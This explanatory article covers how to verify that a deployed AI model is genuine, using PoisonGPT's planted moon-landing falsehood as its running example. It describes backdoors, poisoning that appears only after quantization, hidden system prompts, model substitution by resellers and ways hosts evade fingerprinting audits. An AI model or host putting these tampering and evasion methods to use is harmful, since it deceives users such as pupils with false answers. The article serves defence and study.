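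Finally, verification can fail because it happens too early. The supplier might verify GPT-J on Monday, an intruder might replace a weight file on Tuesday, and the server might restart with the altered file on Wednesday. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The change goes undetected until somebody checks again. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying the model immediately before the software loads it from disk into memory, even if the supplier already verified it after the download.

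### The cost of checking every time

Checking the model at every start means reading and hashing the entire file. Gan and Ghodsi timed this for GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on the main processor of a powerful workstation took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At that rate, hashing Mithril's 24.2-gigabyte GPT-J would take about 73 seconds.

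Larger models take longer to check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that checking a 100-gigabyte model with SHA-256 can take several minutes on an ordinary processor. It adds that a company may have to verify dozens of model variants a day, which can take hours of computing time.

The school's supplier has little excuse for skipping the check, which adds only a minute or so to a download that takes about half an hour for GPT-J at 100 megabits per second. The delay matters more to a company that starts extra servers whenever demand rises, because customers have to wait while each new server checks its copy. Such a company may be tempted to check only once, and could then miss any tampering that happens between that check and the file's use.

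Much of the delay comes from the ordinary hashing method, which processes a file from beginning to end, with each step depending on the one before. Gan and Ghodsi instead split the model into small blocks and hash many of them at once on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs the model. They then hash the results in pairs and repeat this until one hash is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. In most settings, their fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method.

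A Merkle tree gives a different final number from hashing the file straight through, so the publisher and the user have to agree on the method. The GPU approach checks the weights after they have reached the chip that will use them, which leaves an intruder less opportunity to change them on the way. Gan and Ghodsi's program works only on Nvidia's chips, though they expect that others could adapt it.

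### Model files that run malicious code

Altered weights cause harm through the model's output. Some model files can do harm as soon as they are opened, because they run a program on the user's computer. The two problems need different defences, since a file can have one without the other. The PoisonGPT file would be safe to open, and a model whose file installs a password stealer might answer every history question correctly.

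Many older models use pickle, a common format for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python carries them out when it opens the file, including any that an attacker has added. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attacker's command to delete all the user's files comes before the model in the file.

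Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file consists of a short header, with the names and types of the groups of numbers in the model, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no place for instructions, so opening the file can't run an attacker's program. But it doesn't restrict the numbers' values, and a copy of PoisonGPT in safetensors would still output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon.

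Adoption has been growing, partly because of an automatic tool that converts a model and sends its owner the new file for approval. Casey and colleagues examined more than 43,000 of these requests and found that most developers ignored them. A converted file has a new hash, as a compressed copy would, so the original signature doesn't cover it and someone has to sign the new file.

A model download can be unsafe even if its weights are in a safe format. Some models have an unusual design and come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user turns on an option to trust it. This can give a stranger's program full access to the machine. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. They also read hundreds of developers' discussions of the option and found that many people thought it only let the software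 read a description of the model.

Malware scanners are another defence. Hugging Face scans every upload with an antivirus program, a pickle-file inspector and products from outside security companies. It is the only one of the five hubs in Siddiq and colleagues' study with thorough automatic scanning, and none of the five isolates a model's code from the rest of the user's computer. The scanners mostly look for known patterns, so they can miss new attacks, and they concentrate on the saved model files. When the researchers ran four such scanners on the repositories with custom code, none reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads.

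Broader searches produce many false alarms. Siddiq and colleagues used a tool that looks for traces of malicious software, which flagged 6.98% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but about 83% of the matches were to a file format for three-dimensional images. A flag is therefore often weak evidence of malware, though a clean scan offers some reassurance. Neither result shows whether the weights have been altered, because a planted falsehood contains no program for a scanner to find.

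Signing can also help with malicious code if the manifest includes the code files. The supplier can then be sure it is running the publisher's code and not an intruder's. But a signature can't show whether the publisher's own code is safe, so the supplier still has to decide that. A cautious supplier would accept only safetensors files, leave the option to trust outside code switched off, and read the code before making an exception.

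### Who signs models

The clearest example is Nvidia, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and marks them with a "Signed" badge. The badge is only a statement on the website, so users still have to run the verification program to check the file themselves. The signature identifies Nvidia even when another company developed the model. For example, Nvidia illustrates the badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A successful check of that copy shows that the file is the one Nvidia released, but the user relies on Nvidia to have obtained it properly from Meta.

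Google helped write the signing software and recommends that developers use it for every model. It has also tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its model hub. HiddenLayer lists Kaggle among the hubs that are adopting OMS, but OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes this work as an experiment with a prototype. In the prototype, developers upload a model as usual and Kaggle signs it for them through Sigstore, using the identity of their Kaggle account. Only people an organisation has authorised can sign in its name.

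Hugging Face lets developers sign commits, which are individual changes to a repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that the site did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid. That is little help to someone checking whether the site itself can be trusted. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could extend its own signing system to a much larger collection of models.

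There seems to be no published figure for the share of models that are signed. Figures from ordinary software suggest that it will be low wherever signing is voluntary. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) finds that developers or their tools signed 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. The signers tend to be prominent or especially careful about security, so this figure may overstate how often the average developer signs.

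Most of the correct signatures in a smaller study came from automation. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits and found correct signatures on 33.27%. About 87% of the correctly signed commits came from bots or from changes people made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. Without these two groups, the share of commits with correct signatures fell to 9.65%.

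This is a good argument for Kaggle's approach, since far more models would have signatures if developers didn't have to do anything. OpenSSF says users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an impostor, though they would still have to read the name, because an account called "EleuterAI" could get its uploads signed as easily as EleutherAI could. Automatic signing also requires some of the trust in the hub that signatures were supposed to make unnecessary. A hub that both confirms who the uploader is and signs on their behalf could alter a model and then sign it in the uploader's name. That signature would look like any other in the public log. A supplier that doesn't want to rely on the hub needs a signature that EleutherAI made before uploading the model.

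## Checking that the model in use is the one that was signed

EleutherAI's signature covers the files EleutherAI released, but the school's tutor may run on something else. The supplier may have downloaded a compressed copy made by a stranger, or it may rent the model from a hosting company and never hold the files. In either case, the supplier could have a valid signature for GPT-J and still not know which model is answering the pupils.

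### Compressed copies

The usual way to compress a model is to quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. GPT-J's six billion weights take up about 24 gigabytes at 32 bits each, but just over 3 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A common method divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block and a small whole number for each weight. The program that runs the model multiplies the two to get roughly the original weight. If a block's scale is 0.02, a 7 in that block represents 0.14.

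A quantized (compressed) copy of a model usually behaves much like the original but has a different hash, so each quantized copy needs its own signature, as Spoczynski and Melara point out. A publisher can make and sign its own quantized copies. But many people who run models at home use copies in the GGUF format, usually made by someone other than the model's developer.

Liu and Tsai (2026) studied whether an outsider can link a quantized copy back to the original model in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. They describe the copy as Q = T(X; E), where T is the conversion, X is a set of four inputs (W, θ, C and M), and E is the environment in which the conversion ran.

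| Input | What it is |
|---|---|
| W | The full-precision weights that the converter starts from |
| θ | The recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets |
| C | Calibration data, which are statistics on how much each weight matters, collected by running the model on sample text |
| M | Everything in the file besides weights, such as the table for splitting text into pieces and the template for formatting a chat |
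| E | The version of the conversion program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic |

EleutherAI's signature covers only the original GPT-J weights, not files converted from them. Two honest people could convert the same signed weights and get different files because they used different recipes or computers. A supplier whose copy doesn't match either file can't tell whether somebody tampered with it or just converted it differently.

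### Rebuilding a copy to check it

Software developers have faced a similar problem for years. A programmer publishes readable source code, but users run a compiled program, and someone could have added code that isn't in the published source. Reproducible builds solve this by ensuring that compiling the same source code always gives the same file, bit for bit, so anyone can repeat the compilation and compare hashes. After about a decade of engineering, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now pass the project's reproducibility tests.

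Liu and Tsai looked for the equivalent in quantized models. In August 2026, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which contained no weights in that format. They found that none of the other 198 disclosed enough, in the repository and file metadata combined, for an outsider to rebuild one of its files exactly.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because GGUF has no field for recording the build environment, so no file could have passed the study's protocol on its metadata alone. The researchers therefore also searched the model cards. Of these, 19 gave the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program that made the copies, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor or the arithmetic settings. The weights and calibration data were easier to find, and an outsider could obtain both for 148 of the 198. That number is an upper limit, because it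 includes copies of fine-tuned models for which only the model before fine-tuning is public. If the repository itself has to provide the full-precision weights, the number falls to 111.

In a more encouraging part of the study, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Alibaba's Qwen models, all converted by one unusually open publisher. Using only the details in the model cards, they reproduced the weights in one file. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers, and five matched on an Arm processor.

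One missing detail was the full recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a standard 4-bit copy, but the publisher had kept some parts of certain models at higher precision. The other was how the conversion program rounds numbers. To calculate a × b + c, some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale chosen for a block, which changes the stored numbers. One compiler setting makes the programs produce the same result. In the researchers' test, it worsened the model's ability to predict text by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, llama.cpp still did not use this setting by default.

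The eighth file came from an older version of the program, and the researchers could not reproduce it with any of the six setups they tried. When they recreated one model's calibration data with the same sample text and the same version of the program, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the recreated data changed 141 of the model's 335 groups of weights. Anyone who converts a model and wants others to be able to check the copy therefore has to publish the exact calibration file.

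The trial covered only four repositories from one careful publisher, so it can't show how many popular copies an outsider could rebuild with some effort. Three of the seven rebuilt files were among the 198 checked for disclosure, so the number is at least three. The trial does show that the main obstacle for recent copies is missing documentation, which converters could easily provide.

### What a converter's signature leaves out

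If the converter signs the quantized copy, the signature shows who made it but not whether they altered GPT-J during the conversion. To show that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the conversion from EleutherAI's signed weights and get the same file.

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a manifest of all the inputs they used. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and record in a public log whether their result matched, so ordinary users wouldn't have to. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy if the conversion has only one correct result. A draft standard that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2026 covers signatures for both full-precision and quantized weights, but Liu and Tsai note that it does not require the calibration data or a description of the environment detailed enough for a rebuilder to recreate it.

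Accepting a copy that is nearly the same as the rebuilt one is risky, because honest conversions differ from each other in many small ways and an attacker can hide changes among these differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion weights, somebody could change about 2 million weights by the smallest possible step and stay within the normal variation. A carefully aimed attack needs far fewer. By slightly changing the numbers that represent a single word, Liu and Tsai got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". They also redirected the answer to a factual question, as Mithril did with the moon landing. None of their three statistical checks detected either change. A third attempt, on "two plus two equals", failed. An exact comparison of hashes would have caught all three changes.

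But an exact match doesn't show whether the original can be trusted. If someone converts PoisonGPT honestly, everyone who rebuilds the copy will get the same file, and it will still produce the false claim that Gagarin landed on the moon. Attackers can also prepare full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them. The conversion is honest here too, so rebuilding the copy reproduces the fault. A good test score for the original would be misleading, because the fault appears only in the quantized version that people use.

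### Checking only part of a copy

Rebuilding an entire model takes time, so a verifier might prefer to rebuild a few randomly chosen parts. This works poorly when an attacker has altered very little. Suppose a copy has 10,000 parts and 10 of them are altered. A random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting an altered part, and a 0.999 chance of missing. The chance that k independent checks all miss is 0.999^k, so the chance of finding at least one altered part is:

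1 − 0.999^k

With 1,000 checks, the chance of finding an altered part is about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. A verifier who never checks the same part twice needs about 2,590, which is still more than a quarter of the model. If only one part is altered, the verifier must check 9,500 of the 10,000 parts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Real models have many more parts. In Liu and Tsai's example, a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of the size they would check. If 100 of these are altered, about 810,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The verifier would also have to download the whole original to confirm that the parts it rebuilds from are genuine, so it may as well rebuild everything.

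It would be much easier for the school's supplier to download the signed GPT-J, check it, and quantize it on its own computer, since the llama.cpp conversion runs on an ordinary processor. The supplier would then have to trust the conversion program and its own staff, but not a stranger's copy. Rebuilding is more useful for people who lack the disk space or skill to convert a model themselves, and for hubs that want to vouch for the copies they host.

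### Hardware attestation for hosted models

If the supplier rents GPT-J from a hosting company, it has no file to hash. The host could publish the hash of the model it says it is running, but the supplier would have only the host's word that this model is running. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) makes the same objection to signed receipts for each answer, describing them as statements by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

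Hardware attestation gets around this by having a chip make the statement. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's recent chips extend this protection to the GPU and encrypt the data that passes between it and the main processor. Even the host's own administrators, who control the operating system, should be unable to change the model while it runs. For the tutor, the process would go roughly like this:

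1. The host starts a server program inside the protected area. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads, called a measurement.
2. The server program loads GPT-J, computes the hash of the weights and adds it to the evidence.
3. The supplier sends a random number that it has never used before. The reply has to include this number, so the host can't reuse an old statement from a time when it was running the right model.
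4. The chip signs the measurement, the hash of the weights and the random number. Its signing key traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The GPU signs a report of its own.
5. The supplier checks the signatures and whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any of the keys. It then compares the measurement and the hash with the values it has approved.
6. If everything matches, the supplier releases a key. This could be the key that decrypts the weights, or the one that protects the pupils' questions on their way to the server. If anything differs, it releases nothing.

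The chip measures the server program, and that program hashes the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the verifier can trust the reported hash only because it has verified the program that computed it, which is possible if the program's code is open. A host that wrote its own secret server program could make it report any hash. Attestation also leaves less opportunity to change the weights between checking and use, since the program hashes them as it loads them and the hardware then protects them in memory.

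The protection does not slow a server much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at a time, the protected server produced about 3% less text per second. With a single request, it produced about 15% less, but commercial hosts rarely serve one customer at a time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting the link to the GPU adds under 7% overhead for a model of this size and almost none for one with 70 billion weights.

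The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically, without revealing the weights, that the host ran a particular model. It doesn't depend on special hardware, but it is far too slow for most uses. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient known system takes about 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an ordinary server takes to process the same input. These proofs also cover a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. A normal server's answers can differ from that version's, and then even an honest host can't produce a valid proof.

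### What attestation depends on

The supplier now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host's word. If the manufacturer's keys leak or its built-in software has a flaw, a false statement could look genuine. The supplier also needs the right hardware, and *FlashProve-Next* notes that the method doesn't extend to the AI chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves. Somebody also has to choose the approved values. If the supplier copies them from the host's website, a match shows only that the host is running what it says it should be running.

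Physical access is a more serious weakness. According to the survey, these protected areas are designed to resist attacks by software, such as a hostile operating system, and users have to judge separately whether the machine is in a safe place. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere attached a device to the memory of recent servers and recovered secrets from the encrypted data passing through it. They extracted the keys that sign attestations, and could then pass Nvidia's check while running the GPU's work outside the protected area. Intel (2025) responded that its protection still does not cover physical attacks of this kind. So attestation is strong evidence against tampering by a remote intruder or a dishonest employee with only a password, but weaker evidence against tampering by a host willing to open up its own servers.

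Attestation also doesn't check what happens around the model. Most hosted chatbots receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator adds before the user's question and that the user doesn't normally see. The supplier of a history tutor would have good reason to add one that tells the model to be patient and use simple words, but the prompt could also tell it to name Yuri Gagarin whenever a pupil asks about the moon. The weights would still be the genuine GPT-J and the measurement would match, but pupils would get the same false answer that PoisonGPT gives. Adding such an instruction is also much easier than editing the weights.

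The school could ask for the hardware's measurement to include the system prompt. This works if the prompt is fixed and the school has read it. If the supplier's software adds the prompt outside the protected area, the chip receives it only as part of the question.

The host might also run one properly attested server but send most of the questions to another. To prevent this, the pupils' connection has to end inside the protected area and use a key that the chip included in its signed statement. Otherwise the school has proof that a genuine GPT-J is running somewhere, but not that it is answering the pupils' questions.

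### Keeping weights locked until a machine passes

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in protected hardware, released a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It addresses the opposite worry from the school's. Some customers want to run a closed model on their own computers, but the developer has no technical means of controlling the weights once they leave its servers (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Under the standard, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine passes an attestation check.

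The Agentic AI Foundation article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes the process in detail. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the server software that may run them. It is signed by both the developer and a custodian, who looks after the decryption key. The customer's machine requests a random number from the custodian's key service and returns evidence that includes the number. If the evidence matches the manifest, the service encrypts the key so that only that machine can open it. If the machine doesn't renew its permission regularly, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

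Unlike an ordinary certificate, this could restrain people who want an altered model. A customer who wanted to strip the safeguards from a closed model would need readable weights, and the custodian could refuse to unlock them for any software that might allow this. It wouldn't stop anyone from altering GPT-J or any other open model, because anyone can already download the weights unencrypted.

The public demonstration runs as an ordinary program on one computer, with synthetic evidence in place of a chip's signed statement and a placeholder in place of the key, so it doesn't show that the system works on real hardware. It released the placeholder when Siddique gave it an approved measurement and withheld it when he changed the measurement. The 91 tests that come with the standard also use made-up manufacturers' certificates, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. Siddique describes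 them as a self-test, not independent certification. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial data centres, but this is the company's own report.

Even a perfect demonstration would leave two problems. The first is that, as Siddique warns, software with an approved measurement isn't necessarily safe, and a server program with a function for exporting the weights still has that function after it passes. The second is that the customer owns the machine. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the chip's key. A customer with the hardware on its premises is in the best position to carry out the physical attack that Intel excludes.

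### Whether users can detect a substituted model

Most hosting companies don't offer attestation for the models they serve, so customers have to judge from the answers whether they are getting the model that was signed. Hosts have a reason to cheat, since a smaller or more heavily compressed model costs less to run. They may also switch models when their servers are busy.

There is good evidence that some services provide a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and examined three popular ones in detail. They used fingerprinting, which means sending a model a fixed set of questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. Of 24 models offered by the three services, 11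 did not match the model advertised. In two cases, a model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled a small open model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones and missed 5% of the substitutes. At those rates, any one of the 11 mismatches could be an error, but it is very unlikely that all of them are. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its advertised name at all three services, yet the resellers' versions answered only about 37% of the questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with about 84% for Google's own version. The researchers couldn't determine why. A hospital that checked only the model's name would have missed this drop in accuracy.

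A wider survey covered ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained a program to recognise each model by how it sets out its reasoning and answers. The program recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5's. At the gateways offering GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. The low figures suggest substitution but don't prove it, since a gateway could change the answers in other ways, such as cutting off part of the text.

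Neither study provides much evidence about large, established hosts. Zhang and colleagues chose 17 services that operate outside the official channels. Most are run by individuals who don't disclose their identities, and two shut down during the research. A school that rents from a major cloud company faces a smaller risk, but these studies don't measure how much smaller.

A host that uses a close relative of the right model is harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantized versions, and the programs did no better than chance. Asking the model what it is didn't help either, because models can rarely report their own size or compression correctly, and a system prompt can make them give a different name. Comparing answers word for word with the researchers' own copy of the model also failed, because services running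 the right model gave slightly different text even with the randomness switched off. The probabilities the model assigns to each word were the most informative evidence, but a host can decline to provide them. A host that recognises a well-known test question can also send that question to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute.

Later tests use ordinary-looking questions to avoid this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each question once to the service and many times to a genuine copy on the auditor's own machine. It then scores all the answers and ranks the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so over many questions its ranks should be evenly spread. The test did better than two older methods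 at detecting quantized copies, fine-tuned copies and hidden system prompts. But it assumes that the auditor knows the service's settings, which hosts often don't disclose.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such differences. It uses the genuine model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

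The test first adjusts for the service's apparent temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. It then counts the answers with a z above 3, which the genuine model would rarely produce, and flags the service if there are too many. An audit of 200 questions costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes of computing.

The researchers tried this test on 26 services running two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They assumed the services were honest, based on documentation and a short check, and the test flagged each one at most 7% of the time. They then simulated a host that answers 10% of questions with a different model. In 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, the test caught the host at least 69% of the time. The researchers compared it with Zhu and colleagues' test in two combinations, setting that test's threshold to allow for the same range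 of honest settings. Zhu and colleagues' test caught none of the substitutions in either.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous version of the same model. In one setup, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. Added instructions were easier to detect. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged the change in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This suggests that tests based on a model's answers can detect some changes that attestation misses, though an instruction that affects only one topic would be much harder to find than one that changes every answer.

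These newer tests all need a genuine copy of the model for comparison, so an outsider can use them only for open models. They are also better suited to catching a host that substitutes a cheaper model to save money than one that plants a falsehood. A cheaper model writes differently on every subject, so a few hundred questions are enough to reveal it. PoisonGPT, by Mithril's account, differs from GPT-J on only one subject, the moon landing. Mei and colleagues' test flags a service only if more than five to eight of the 200 answers look wrong, depending on the setup. A random set of 200 questions might not mention the moon, so a host that had swapped GPT-J for PoisonGPT would almost certainly pass unless the auditor asked repeatedly about the altered fact.

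## Checking how the model was trained

If EleutherAI itself had planted the Gagarin falsehood in GPT-J, every check described so far could still pass. To learn about a fault that predates the signing, the school needs a provenance claim, which names the process and inputs that produced the model. It also needs some reason to believe that claim.

A publisher can support such a claim by signing a written record, training on hardware that records what it does, letting other people rerun the training, or proving mathematically that it followed the stated procedure. In every case, a checker has to verify a long series of small changes to the model's weights. At each step, the training program gives the model a batch of text, works out how to change the weights so that the model predicts that text slightly better, and makes the change. A large run has tens of thousands of steps or more, and developers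 usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every so often.

### A signed record

The cheapest option is a signed list of what went into the model. Software companies already publish such lists, called bills of materials, for their programs. SLSA, a security framework for ordinary software, similarly uses signed statements of how a company built a program. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries set out what a bill of materials for AI should contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* lists seven groups of information, including how the developer produced each model's weights and where the datasets came from. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the guidance also covers hashes and a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it derives from.

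To make such a record for GPT-J, EleutherAI would hash the Pile, the training program and the finished weights, list the hashes with a description of the training, and sign the document. This takes almost no computing power and works for a model of any size. But the user has to trust that the record is accurate. Aguirre and Millet point out in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (2024) that a developer could present a false or partial dataset and nobody could tell. They expect honest developers to leave things out too, because training is often experimental and companies have reasons to under-report how many unplanned changes they made.

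An honest record from EleutherAI would expose PoisonGPT, but only through the hash of the weights, which a signed manifest provides with less work. The record is more useful after somebody has found a problem. If a model turns out to be biased, CoSAI expects auditors to trace its lineage back to the dataset responsible. CoSAI also suggests that organisations could automatically reject models trained on data they don't trust. Both uses depend on publishers filling in the record properly, and so far many don't. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found that bills of materials generated from Hugging Face repositories had the complete required structure but only limited information specific to AI.

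### Training on attested hardware

AICert, the product that Huynh and Hardouin announced alongside PoisonGPT, replaces the publisher's word with a record made by the machine that does the training. Mithril released version 1.0 about a year later, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores hashes of a computer's software as it starts up. Mithril's documentation, mainly *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, describes roughly these steps:

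1. The developer chooses a model, a dataset and the training settings, and specifies the exact version of each.
2. AICert rents a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The machine starts from a fixed system image that anyone can inspect, and the TPM records a hash of each layer of software.
3. AICert downloads the model and the dataset and records their hashes.
4. It fine-tunes the model with the connection to the outside cut off, so that the training program can't fetch any other data.
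5. It records the hash of the finished weights.
6. The TPM signs all the hashes with a key that the cloud provider vouches for.
7. The user's copy of AICert compares the software hashes with known values. The user has to compare the hashes of the inputs and the finished weights by hand.

The worked example in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) fine-tunes TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on a single Nvidia A100, and Mithril reports no slowdown. Other work suggests that the overhead is low. *Atlas* (2025) cites a team that fine-tuned Llama 2 inside protected areas of a processor with less than 10% overhead. *PAL\*M* (2026) extends attested fine-tuning to the Nvidia H100 and adds a way to hash large datasets that the program reads in random order. A developer may not need protected GPUs. The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) fine-tunes at full speed on ordinary chips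 while recording hashes, and later recomputes the recorded work inside a protected processor.

AICert isn't ready for a school to rely on. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* warns against using the tool in production, and Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that no third party had audited it. A copy of the project's page from May 2025 shows no change to the code since June 2024. Users also have to trust Microsoft and AICert's software. Mithril's instructions have them compare some inputs by SHA-1, an older hashing method, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest publisher might therefore be able to show people a clean dataset and train on a poisoned one with the same hash.

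A larger gap is that AICert covers only fine-tuning. It treats the developer's starting model as another hashed input, so any fault in that model carries over to the fine-tuned one. Nobody can make an AICert record of GPT-J's original training now, because the machine has to record training as it happens.

Aguirre and Millet go too far when they write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors". A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Mithril warns in its documentation that AICert doesn't examine the code or data for such threats. If Mithril had edited GPT-J after a certified run, the hash of the weights would no longer have matched the one in the certificate. But it could have used AICert to fine-tune GPT-J on text that credits Gagarin with the moon landing and received a valid certificate.

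### Why rerunning gives different weights

Someone who doubts a training record could repeat the training it describes and compare the results, as people do with reproducible builds of ordinary software. With AI training the results almost never match, because computers round their arithmetic, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still affects the last ones. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines the parts in an order that depends on the chip.

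In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation gives 0 on one Nvidia GPU and 0.0020 on another. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so these differences can build up until two runs produce visibly different models. Chips also generate random numbers differently, and changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order of the training data. An auditor who reran GPT-J's training and got different weights would therefore learn almost nothing about whether EleutherAI's account was true.

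### Making a run repeatable

Removing all of these differences is possible but expensive. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone could repeat any step exactly. They rewrote the basic operations to add numbers in a fixed order and give the same result, bit for bit, on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. They also kept the data in the same order regardless of how many GPUs were used. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can replay a step on one machine and compare its hash with the published one.

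The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100s, about five times as long as a standard run would have taken. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained the model on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Gensyn's model averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against OLMo's 31.9. The lower score is a serious drawback for a supplier who wants a good tutor.

Gensyn argues that the final hash proves the model was trained exactly as declared, but this is true only once somebody has replayed all 80,957 steps. Judging by the original training time, that would take a single H100 roughly two to four years, so Gensyn hopes that many auditors will each check a few steps. But if a dishonest trainer slipped in one false step, replaying 1,000 steps chosen at random would have about a 1.2% chance of finding it. Gensyn also calls its library of repeatable operations proprietary, so auditors who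 can't inspect it have to trust it.

Making training repeatable slows it down much less if the auditor has the same hardware as the trainer. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Eight H100s are within reach of a large company or a government but not a school, and matching the cluster behind one of today's leading models would be hard for almost anyone.

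Another way to save effort is to have two or more parties carry out the same training and compare their results. In *Verde* (2025), a referee finds the first training step where the parties' hashes differ, then the first operation within that step that differs, and recomputes only that operation. This exposes a false result as long as at least one party is honest. The repeatable arithmetic this requires added around 60% to the computing time on a Llama model with about a billion weights, and someone must also pay for the training at least twice.

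If EleutherAI had trained GPT-J in a repeatable way, Mithril's copy would not have matched the final hash. Mithril couldn't have passed off the edit as one more training step either, because anyone who replayed that step would have got different weights.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a publisher show that it had followed the stated steps without revealing the data or the weights, and nobody would have to rerun the training. The publisher first commits to the data and weights by publishing a kind of fingerprint that it can't later match to anything else. It then proves that it calculated the changes to the weights correctly at each step. The user needs to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

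Proofs that a server ran a particular model are already slow, and proofs of training are much slower because a run has so many steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several earlier systems. Of these, Kaizen handles the largest network, an image-recognition network with 10.1 million weights, and takes 882 seconds to prove each training step. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take about 2.3 years, even for this network, which is about 160 times smaller than OPEN-1B.

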